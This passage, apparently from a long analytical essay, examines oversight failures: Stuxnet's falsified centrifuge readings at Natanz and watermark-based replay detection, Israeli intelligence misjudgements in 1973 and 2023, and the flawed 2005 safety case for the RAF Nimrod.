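Whether Stuxnet caused the loss is less certain. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted. They considered whether a badly made batch of centrifuges was to blame, but that would not explain why the machines ran for months before failing. Stuxnet's code contained a frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the normal setting for an IR-1 centrifuge, which is good evidence that the attackers intended to damage these machines but not that they succeeded. In *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*, Albright and Stricker still said only that the attack "likely destroyed 1,000 centrifuges",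 and added that Iran had largely recovered.

The valve attack left even weaker evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimated that the attack could have destroyed up to a third of the centrifuges in a cascade, or up to about 18 percent if the centrifuges in the stage where gas enters survived. Up to 20 percent of the plant's centrifuges crashed during its first phase, but the Institute noted that incompetent operation could have caused as many crashes.

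Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme also differ. Langner puts it at two years. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the Institute found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

The share of the damage caused by the false readings is even harder to estimate. The loss of the 1,000 centrifuges is usually attributed to the speed attack, which used the cruder deception. An accurate speed display might not have saved the rotors during the first fifteen minutes, but if anyone had been watching it, engineers would have had about a month to find the cause before the next attack.

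### Why the failures looked ordinary

The IR-1 is a copy of a European design from around 1970, and Iran never ran it reliably. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, a cascade of 164 centrifuges loses one about every three weeks, so a few extra failures would hardly stand out. Langner points to an official photograph of Ahmadinejad in the control room in 2008. A screen in it shows two grey dots, which mark failed centrifuges, and nobody had thought them embarrassing enough to hide. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke, and in the summer of 2010 it had about 5,000 spares for about 4,000 in operation.

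Langner argues that the attackers took advantage of this. The valve attack monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before the gas turned solid. Letting the attack continue could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, but engineers would easily have found the cause. In a passage quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

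During the speed attack the grey dots were probably accurate, because the 2009 version left the protection system alone. The operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but not that the motors had been running at the wrong speed. An engineer with false or no information about the cause would naturally suspect the rotors, which had a long record of breaking. In *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her book *Countdown to Zero Day*, Kim Zetter describes the cause as a mystery to the inspectors and apparently to the plant's technicians too.

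The later version also defeated an obvious check on the controllers. Symantec found that Stuxnet hid its malicious code from any engineer who used an infected computer to examine a controller's program.

### Evidence from outside the control system

The broken machines were evidence that Stuxnet could not alter. Workers who removed damaged centrifuges had to line them up for the IAEA's inspectors, according to *How digital detectives deciphered Stuxnet* (l33tdawg, 2011). The agency also had cameras outside the cascade rooms. Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet* quotes a Wired account in which inspectors reviewed the footage in early 2010 and were stunned by how many machines the workers were replacing.

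These counts were a check on the plant's condition, but they revealed a problem only after the centrifuges had broken. They also did not show the cause, and Iran had never let the IAEA see the control equipment in enough detail to identify the controllers. The plant's output would not have helped much, because production of enriched uranium rose while the cascades were being disconnected.

Other evidence was available earlier. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. An infected monitoring computer also contacted the controllers every five seconds in a way that a specialist would have recognised within hours. A simple instrument that measured the rotors' speed without passing its readings through the controllers would have given better evidence than either. But nobody at Natanz had an obvious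 reason to install one, since any speed shown on a screen would have looked normal.

### How a random signal exposes a replay

In 2009, before Stuxnet was discovered, the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed sensor readings. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the attack to a burglar who records a security camera's picture of an empty room and plays it back during the burglary.

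Many control systems have a fault detector, which predicts each sensor reading and raises an alarm if its prediction errors grow too large. Replayed readings can get past it because they are real readings from the same plant and produce the normal pattern of errors. Liu, Mo and Johansson show in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that in many systems the chance of an alarm during a replay falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate. In some systems, the detector's predictions diverge from the recorded readings, so it catches the replay on its own.

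In Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, now called physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands. A valve might open slightly more or less than it otherwise would, by an unpredictable amount. The detector uses this amount to check whether the pressure responds. An earlier recording contains the response to an earlier random signal, not the current one.

For a single sensor, the detection statistic is

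*g* = Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)² / *σ*²,

where *y* is a reading, *ŷ* is the detector's prediction, *σ*² is the normal variance of the prediction error, and the sum covers a fixed number of recent readings. In normal operation each term averages 1, so *g* averages 20 over 20 readings. The detector raises an alarm when *g* passes a threshold, which engineers choose to keep false alarms acceptably rare.

Suppose each random command affects only the next reading, and adds a variance of *s*² to it. Without an attack, the detector allows for the signal and each term still averages 1. During a replay each term averages

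1 + 2*s*²/*σ*².

The 2 appears because two unrelated signals now contribute to the error. The recorded reading contains the response to an old signal, while the prediction includes the response to the new one.

The table takes *σ*² = 1 and sets the threshold so that a healthy plant triggers a false alarm in 1 percent of windows.

| Variance added by the watermark (*s*²) | Average of each term during a replay | Chance of an alarm from 20 readings | Chance of an alarm from 100 readings |
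|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54% | 99% |
| 1 | 3 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Without a watermark, the detector misses 99 percent of replays, and collecting more readings does not reduce that rate. With a watermark, the detector becomes more reliable as the signal gets stronger or the wait gets longer.

### What the watermark costs

The random signal disturbs the process it protects. In this example, the figures in the first column are also the extra variance in the real pressure, which the plant has to tolerate every day, even if no one ever attacks. Liu and colleagues set out the general case, in which the added control cost and the rise in the average statistic are both proportional to the variance of the random signal. Doubling the protection, as measured by the rise in the statistic, therefore doubles the added control cost. This might have been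 a serious drawback at Natanz, because even a slight increase in pressure can make the centrifuges less efficient.

Engineers can limit the loss of performance by choosing the random signal that gives the most detection for a fixed loss, or by using the signal only part of the time. A different design scrambles each sensor's output at the source and unscrambles it on arrival. This doesn't alter the commands, so it doesn't reduce performance while there is no attack, but the scrambling has to happen somewhere the attacker cannot reach. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) adds a randomly delayed version of the system's estimated state to the commands. Its analysis suggests that this could improve on ordinary watermarks in both detection and performance. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to adjust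 the watermark in machine tool controllers.

### Attackers who understand the plant

A watermark catches an attacker who plays back a recording, but it may miss one who can calculate how the plant would have responded to each command and send false readings to match. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme fails against attackers who learn the system's physical behaviour. This is a realistic worry, since Langner believes Stuxnet's makers tested it on a working copy of a cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride.

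*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes one response, which is to vary the control system unpredictably over time so that an eavesdropper has trouble learning how the plant behaves.

Where the watermark test runs matters as much as its mathematics. If engineers had put the test in the infected controllers at Natanz, the speed attack would have suspended it along with the rest of the normal program. In the valve attack, malicious code on the same controller could have changed the test or suppressed its alarm. The test needs to run on a separate computer that the infected controller cannot reprogram, and that computer should raise an alarm if the readings stop arriving.

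The defender also needs a good model of the plant, because a poor prediction looks much like an attack. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the model while the plant is running. Most of the early theory covered linear systems, in which a response is proportional to its cause, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends replay detection to nonlinear systems. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (November 2026) applies watermarking to machines that steer by camera. No simple formula predicts the next image, so the detector uses a trained model of how a compressed version of the scene should change after each command. It builds up evidence over several images before flagging the video as a recording.

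## Israel's intelligence assessment before the 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had assured the government that war was unlikely, and it held to that estimate until the morning of the attack. Aman had many accurate reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but explained them away, while the country's leaders were reassured by the silence of listening devices that were off for most of the week. Nobody had falsified Aman's instruments, as attackers later did at Natanz. Israel eventually drove both armies back but suffered more than 8,000 casualties, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*.

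### Why Israel's defence depended on a warning

Israel had a small regular army and needed reservists to fight a large war. Keeping them on duty all year would have taken too many people from their jobs, so the army planned to call them up when war was close, and its leaders expected at least 48 hours' notice. Kuperwasser (2007), who had run Aman's research division until the year before, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that Israel's defence strategy still depended largely on Aman's early warning.

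In 1973 Aman was the only body in Israel that assessed intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the cabinet all received the same estimate. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, found that Aman's director, Major General Eli Zeira, had promised the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The commission saw no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army trusted the promise so completely that nobody made a detailed plan for the regular troops to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts without the reserves. Such a plan would have cost very little compared with a mobilisation.

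### The assumption behind the estimate

Aman's analysts assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and disable its main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. These assumptions became known as "the conception". According to The Wilson Quarterly, the analysts expected Egypt to wait for long-range aircraft and Scud missiles, which could deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt.

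The claim about Egypt was partly a guess about what Egypt wanted. Egypt would need to reach Israel's airfields to defeat Israel outright, but not to cross the Suez Canal and dig in under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a limited war of that kind, so Aman was waiting for weapons that Sadat no longer considered necessary. The claim about Syria had no support apart from the claim about Egypt, so one mistake left both fronts unprepared.

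### How a correct estimate in May raised trust

In May 1973 Egypt held an exercise called Tahrir 23, and Israel's army prepared for war. Aman judged an attack unlikely, and none came. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that secret listening devices in Egypt had picked up evidence that the troops were only exercising. Senior officials came away confident that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' warning of a real war.

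The episode did not justify that much confidence. Aman had shown that it could recognise an exercise, which is evidence of a low false-alarm rate. But its miss rate was still unknown, because an agency that always predicted peace would also have been right in May. There was somewhat more reason to trust the devices, since they had picked up real Egyptian messages. However, officers planning a surprise attack have more reason to avoid the telephone than officers running an exercise.

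### The first week of October

The table combines the Commission's account with Israel Hayom's.

| Date in 1973 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 October | Egypt begins another exercise, Tahrir 41, to conceal its preparations for an attack |
| Night of 4–5 October | Soviet advisers and their families leave Egypt and Syria in a hurry |
| Friday 5 October | Aerial photographs suggest unprecedented Egyptian preparations; Aman still puts war at "low probability" |
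| Saturday 6 October, about 4.30 a.m. | Zeira reports that war will begin at 6 p.m. |
| Saturday 6 October, about 2 p.m. | Egypt and Syria attack |

The Agranat Commission found that the size of the enemy forces at the front was unprecedented. Aman's analysts nevertheless decided that Egypt was holding an exercise like earlier ones and that Syria's deployment was defensive. An army rehearsing a canal crossing moves much the same troops, boats and guns as an army about to cross, so more reports of troops and guns gave the analysts little reason to change their minds. The Soviet departure was stronger evidence of an attack, because an exercise would not explain the evacuation of families. Zeira called it the most problematic sign so far, but still concluded, "I don't see the Egyptians and the Syrians attacking us."

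Saturday's warning came from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It gave the army nine and a half hours of warning instead of 48. The army thought it had thirteen and a half hours because Zeira gave the wrong time for the attack.

### The listening devices that were off

Officials called the devices the "special means of collection", and the few who knew of them also called them Israel's "insurance policy". The journalist Howard Blum, quoted in Israel Hayom, describes battery-powered devices on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. A signal from Israel turned them on, and operators could then hear calls on the lines and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The batteries did not last long, and replacing them would have meant sending commandos into Egypt.

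In the summer of 1973 the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment, though accounts differ on whether it was one of the special means. Aman then kept these devices off except for a few hours of testing every few weeks, and only Zeira could order their use. In the first week of October several of his senior officers asked him to turn them on, and he refused. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph thinks that Zeira feared losing the devices and was convinced that no war was coming. Caution made sense in a quiet month, but Israel had installed the devices to give warning when war threatened.

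Zeira's superiors thought the devices were on. On Friday morning the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked him whether any of the chatter on the Egyptian lines was unusual, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." The chief of staff, David Elazar, said after the war that he had twice asked Zeira whether all sources were in use and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar knew what the devices could do, so he took their silence to mean everything was all right. Israel Galili, a minister close to Prime Minister Golda Meir, told the Commission that he had been completely certain they were on the whole time.

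In *The "Special Means of Collection"*, Bar-Joseph (2013) argues that this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel, despite its wealth of information, failed to call up the reserves in time. A leader who believes that the best source is switched on and has picked up nothing will find other warnings less alarming.

A simple calculation shows how much the misunderstanding could matter. Let *p* be the chance of war on all the other evidence, *q* the chance that the devices are on, and *c* the chance that they would pick up signs of a coming attack if they were on. If they never give a false warning, then

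P(war given silence) = *p*(1 − *qc*) / (1 − *pqc*).

The table assumes that *p* is 20 percent.

| Chance that the devices are on (*q*) | Chance that they would detect an attack if on (*c*) | Chance of war after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% | 17% |
| 0% | Any | 20% |

Elazar and Galili interpreted the silence as if the devices were on. While the devices were off, the silence provided no information.

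### What remains disputed

Forty years after the war, Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document by the devices' operator to prove that they had been on from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday. He said the operator heard nothing of value in more than nine hours. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees that the devices were used to listen, not just tested, and cites a Friday afternoon telegram that listed the lines and the little they had yielded. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit in charge of operating the devices, says that Zeira authorised only a technical check, which had to end by 6 a.m. In his view, the devices had been off for at least three hours when Zeira told Dayan that the lines were quiet. Zeira replies that a technical check takes fifteen minutes.

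In both versions, the devices were off from Monday until Thursday night, while there was still time for an orderly call-up. Zeira's document may rebut the charge about Friday, but it does not explain why his superiors believed for most of the week that the devices were on.

Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira meant to mislead his superiors, but this is harder to establish. The main evidence that Zeira lied outright is Elazar's later account, and Elazar had reason to stress the claim because he had lost his job over the surprise. Zeira told the Commission that he did not refer decisions within his own authority to his superiors. That explains why he did not ask Elazar's permission to leave the devices off, but not why he let Elazar think they were on.

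The devices might not have helped anyway. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, doubts they would have added anything important. Kipnis says that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the final orders to attack in paper envelopes. But Uri Naaman, then a junior intelligence officer, recalls that the devices confirmed preparations for war once they were fully on. In terms of the formula, Bar-Joseph argues that *q* was close to zero, and Shapira and Kipnis argue that *c* was small. If either argument is right, the silence deserved little weight.

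Bar-Joseph and Kipnis also disagree about whom to blame. In Aderet (2023), *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, Bar-Joseph calls the surprise "an individual failure by the Military Intelligence chief". Kipnis puts more of the blame on Meir and Dayan, who expected Sadat to try secret diplomacy first. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of Aman's collection department, remembers meetings at which the research chief, Aryeh Shalev, asked whether anyone disagreed with the estimate and nobody raised a hand. Zeira's forceful personality cannot easily explain their silence, because he was not running those meetings.

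### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

The Agranat Commission called for Zeira, Shalev and Elazar to lose their posts. It found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of the week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the armies facing them, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This standard is sensible because, when a large army stands at full alert on the border, an all-clear has to be very reliable to justify leaving the reserves at home.

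The Commission was gentler with the politicians. It praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on Saturday morning, and it cleared Dayan, deciding that he had no duty to order more precautions than his generals advised. Dayan had relied on Zeira's estimate just as Elazar had, but Elazar lost his job partly for doing so.

### Rival assessors and a devil's advocate

The Commission also blamed Aman's monopoly on intelligence assessment. It recommended giving the Mossad its own analysts, the foreign ministry stronger ones, and the prime minister an independent intelligence adviser. Aman would have kept to military questions. According to Roll's *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (2025), a commission in 1963 had already made some of the same proposals, with little result.

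Kuperwasser reports that the Mossad, the foreign ministry, the domestic security service Shin Bet and the army's regional commands all acquired their own analysts, though only Aman could put together a complete picture. Attempts to appoint an adviser were short-lived, because the agencies opposed the idea and prime ministers preferred to deal with the agencies directly. Roll concludes that most of the recommendations never became established, and blames inertia, resistance from Aman and politicians' lack of interest.

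Aman also has a devil's advocate office, whose officers write papers against the directorate's own estimates and send them straight to its director and the country's main decision-makers. They also examine sudden, unexpected dangers. Any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo, and Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise those who do. Analysts seldom write one. He suggests that the official estimate may already include their views. Analysts may also doubt that a memo would change anything, and they may be less likely to tell Kuperwasser this because he used to head the division.

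### Whether such failures are inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent failures of this kind. He held that the evidence is too ambiguous for certainty and that reforms lose their effect over time. He attributed major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He considered devil's advocates and competing assessments to be remedies that, when they are practical at all, create new problems while solving old ones.

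Officers assigned to play devil's advocate will disagree whether or not an attack is coming, so their disagreement alone is no evidence of danger. Leaders have to judge the arguments, and a busy minister who has read many dissenting papers may stop reading them. Competing assessors can all be wrong together, as the rating agencies were. If they disagree, a leader can choose the estimate that suits existing policy.

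Bar-Joseph's account of 1973 suggests, in reply to Betts, that people can check whether a listening device is on even when the enemy's intentions are ambiguous. Elazar did ask, by his own account, but he asked the man whose estimate he was trying to check. A daily record of which sources were in use, sent directly from the operators to everyone who relied on those sources, could have corrected his mistake.

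Others accept that warnings will fail and want Israel to depend on them less. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel whose view Roll describes, argues that the army must be able to defeat an attack that comes without warning. Roll agrees that Israel will have to rely less on strategic intelligence but thinks it is too early to give up on it. He adds that good institutions matter even more if warning is as difficult as the pessimists believe. Even if some surprises are inevitable, a country can try to make them rarer and less damaging.

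### What the inquiries into 7 October 2023 found

Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border barrier on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, and killed more than 1,200 people in Israel. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that two weeks earlier the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had warned his staff in a letter that the error of 1973 could happen again.

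The army published findings from its own inquiry in February 2025. According to Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas invasion plan in 2018 and dismissed it as unrealistic. They believed Hamas was a pragmatic movement that Israel could do business with, and they looked for explanations that fitted this belief, much as analysts in 1973 had fitted the evidence to the conception. The inquiry concluded that "an illusion of certainty was created". Gaza was completely quiet for the 24 hours before the attack, and no one in intelligence flagged this as suspicious.

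The army also relied on reassuring intelligence much as it had in 1973. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the army trusted its intelligence and the barrier to prevent a large ground attack, although it had designed the barrier for mass protests and small infiltrations.

Some of the apparent quiet was due to gaps in surveillance. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200 concentrated on Hamas's senior leaders and, as a matter of policy, did not track lower-ranking commanders. It therefore was not actively monitoring the hundreds of communication devices that Hamas fighters switched on that night. In May 2023 an intelligence officer in the army's southern command warned that the unit was collecting too little on Gaza, but the gaps remained.

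Shin Bet noticed one sign, the activation of a group of SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed it because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. Hamas had originally planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of 2022, according to Ynetnews. If the earlier SIM cards were for that postponed attack, the agents took reassurance from a sign of danger.

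The reforms that followed 1973 did produce dissent. The head of the devil's advocate office warned four times in the three weeks before the October 2023 attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how superiors also dismissed warnings from junior analysts and border lookouts. Aman no longer had a monopoly on intelligence assessment, since it shared the job of assessing Gaza with Shin Bet, but both misjudged Hamas. Roll points out that the political leaders shared the mistaken belief and had done much to create it.

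This supports Betts's claim that leaders can dismiss a correct warning. The reforms may still have been useful, because nobody can count the surprises that dissenters may have helped prevent in the intervening fifty years.

According to JNS, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 inquiries, interviewed 80 officials and found in November 2025 that the intelligence Israel already had "could and should have led to an alert". The panel considered some of the army's inquiries inadequate. i24NEWS reports that none had examined how officers handled intelligence in the years before the attack, or the failures over the invasion plan, known as "Jericho Wall". Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, had previously run Aman, but he first heard of the Jericho Wall report two weeks into the war.

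The army then appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate the plan. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He was shocked to find that some officers had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture.

So far the army and Shin Bet have largely investigated themselves. They have a stake in the result, and their investigations leave out the politicians who shared their beliefs. *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026 for a bill to create an independent state commission. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu opposes the inquiry, and the bill must pass three more votes to become law.

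## The safety case for the RAF Nimrod

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In March 2005 the Ministry of Defence and its contractors finished one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Eighteen months later a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that probably killed them, but officials had graded it as tolerable. Like Israel's analysts in 1973, the people who prepared the safety case started from a reassuring belief and fitted the evidence to it.

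### Why British industry and defence adopted safety cases

Until 1974, British workplace safety depended on detailed rules for each industry, usually written after an accident. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's regulator of military flying, explains that such rules could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead and left employers to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but they became common in dangerous industries. Nuclear operators had needed them since 1965. After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a similar requirement for offshore platforms. The Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002.

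Under detailed rules, an inspector has to find a breach. With a safety case, the operator, who usually knows the system best, has to show that it is safe, so missing evidence counts against the operator. The manual compares this to a trial without a presumption of innocence.

The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. To show that a fire in one compartment will not destroy an aircraft, an engineer might argue that fuel rarely leaks there, that nothing there is hot enough to ignite it, and that a suppression system would put out any fire. The engineer could then test these claims using leak records, temperature measurements and an inspection of the suppression system.

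### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out aboard Nimrod XV230 just after it had refuelled from a tanker during a routine mission over Helmand. The fire was low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach it and no automatic system could put it out. The aircraft exploded in mid-air. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

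The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no doubt that the cross-feed duct ignited the fuel. This pipe carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart an engine in flight, according to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. It reached about 400 degrees Celsius and ran close to fuel pipes through a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay.

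The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. It would have left another tank through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay through joints. A leak from a coupling between fuel pipes was the next most likely source.

The cause of the crash remains only probable, because enemy forces cut short the investigation of the site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The safety case was still wrong about the fire hazard, whether or not that hazard caused this crash.

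If the fuel overflowed, every part of the aircraft may have been working as designed, so a search for broken parts might have found nothing. The danger came from three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that used hot air from the duct in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Finding the danger required someone to consider all three together, as a safety case should.

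### How three organisations produced the safety case

Work on the safety case began in April 2001 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

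When BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning they still needed work, and 30 percent "unclassified", meaning nobody had given them a risk category. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. According to the Review's summary, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

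The project team had given a relatively junior person the job of managing the work, and it approved BAE Systems' reports without reading them carefully. It then graded H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that the chance of an explosion in the bay had been put at "improbable". According to Army Technology, he admitted that a higher grade would have been right and would have required further action.

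QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The project team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ's signature made the case look independently checked when it was not.

In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

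BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures properly and apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

### What the safety case got wrong

The manual of the Military Aviation Authority compares the entries about this part of the aircraft with the facts.

| Entry in the safety case | Actual condition |
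|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the hot-air ducts | It had gaps, left some parts bare and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

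If the last estimate covered the whole aircraft, a fleet of forty Nimrods flying continuously would have had about one leak every three years.

Errors like these multiply. Suppose the chance of a fatal fire is the chance of a leak, times the chance that the duct is hot, times the chance that nothing puts the fire out. If engineers assume that the duct is hot for 2 percent of a flight when it is always hot, they understate the risk by a factor of 50. If they also assume that a system that doesn't exist would put out 90 percent of fires, they understate it by another factor of 10. If leaks are 30 times as common as they think, the combined error is a factor of 15,000. A risk they put at one fatal fire per billion flying hours would be about one per 67,000.

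Aircrew could have corrected the entry about engine start, and mechanics knew about the leaks. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main diagnosis was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they already believed, so an open hazard would look to them like an incomplete form rather than a possible danger.

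Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours in all, without a fire of this kind. A rule of thumb from medical statistics would then give 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below 3 in 300,000 hours, or one in 100,000. At that rate, the fleet would still lose an aircraft this way every ten years on average. Only flights with air-to-air refuelling exposed the aircraft to the most likely cause. If those flights made up a tenth of the hours, the limit for them would be one in 10,000 hours. The aircraft were also getting older, so their early years were a poor guide to their condition in 2005.

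The RAF had lost earlier Nimrods to other causes, and in one case the crew had to ditch in the sea because they could not put out a fire. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s. Each leak that did not catch fire made the next seem more normal, and people came to treat these repeated warnings as proof that leaks were harmless.

Pressure on the ministry made this belief easier to leave unexamined. In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that shrinking resources and an ageing aircraft threatened the fleet's safety. Officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level" comment. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the ministry later dropped the inspectorate and full airworthiness audits. The ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut costs by 20 percent in about five years. Baber and his colleagues gave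 the safety case less attention partly because they were busy making those savings. The cuts explain the project team's neglect better than they explain the errors at BAE Systems or QinetiQ.

### Why three organisations did not provide three checks

Each organisation could say that another was responsible. BAE Systems passed unresolved hazards on to the ministry by noting that they needed "further work". The project team relied on the manufacturer's expertise and on the signature of its independent adviser, QinetiQ, which had supported work it had not read.

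A simple model shows how much protection this removes. If a first checker and two later checkers each miss 20 percent of serious hazards when they do the work, and their mistakes are independent, all three together miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A later checker who signs without looking catches nothing that the first one missed. The last column of the table adds the possibility that the first checker takes less care because others are supposed to look afterwards.

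| How often each later checker does the work | Combined miss rate if the first checker misses 20% | Combined miss rate if the first checker misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Half the time | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Never | 20% | 40% |

One careful checker working alone, with a miss rate of 20 percent, would do better than three who leave the work to one another. Readers also become more confident when they see the signatures, so they underestimate the miss rate just as it rises. The later checkers on the Nimrod hardly assessed the evidence, unlike the rating agencies, whose models failed together.

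### Whether the safety case itself did harm

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. For XV230, there is clearer evidence that the safety case was a missed opportunity to fix the duct. The ministry had already flown the aircraft for three decades with neither a safety case nor a fix, so there is little sign that anyone dropped a precaution because of the new document.

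The safety case may still have discouraged new precautions, because anyone who read that the bay had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there. Useful precautions were available. After another Nimrod leaked fuel in November 2007, the ministry suspended air-to-air refuelling for the whole fleet, and in 2009 it grounded aircraft to replace hot-air ducts and fuel seals. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Such a case would very probably have found the hazard, but it is less certain that a ministry under so much financial pressure would have acted in time.

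### Leveson's objection

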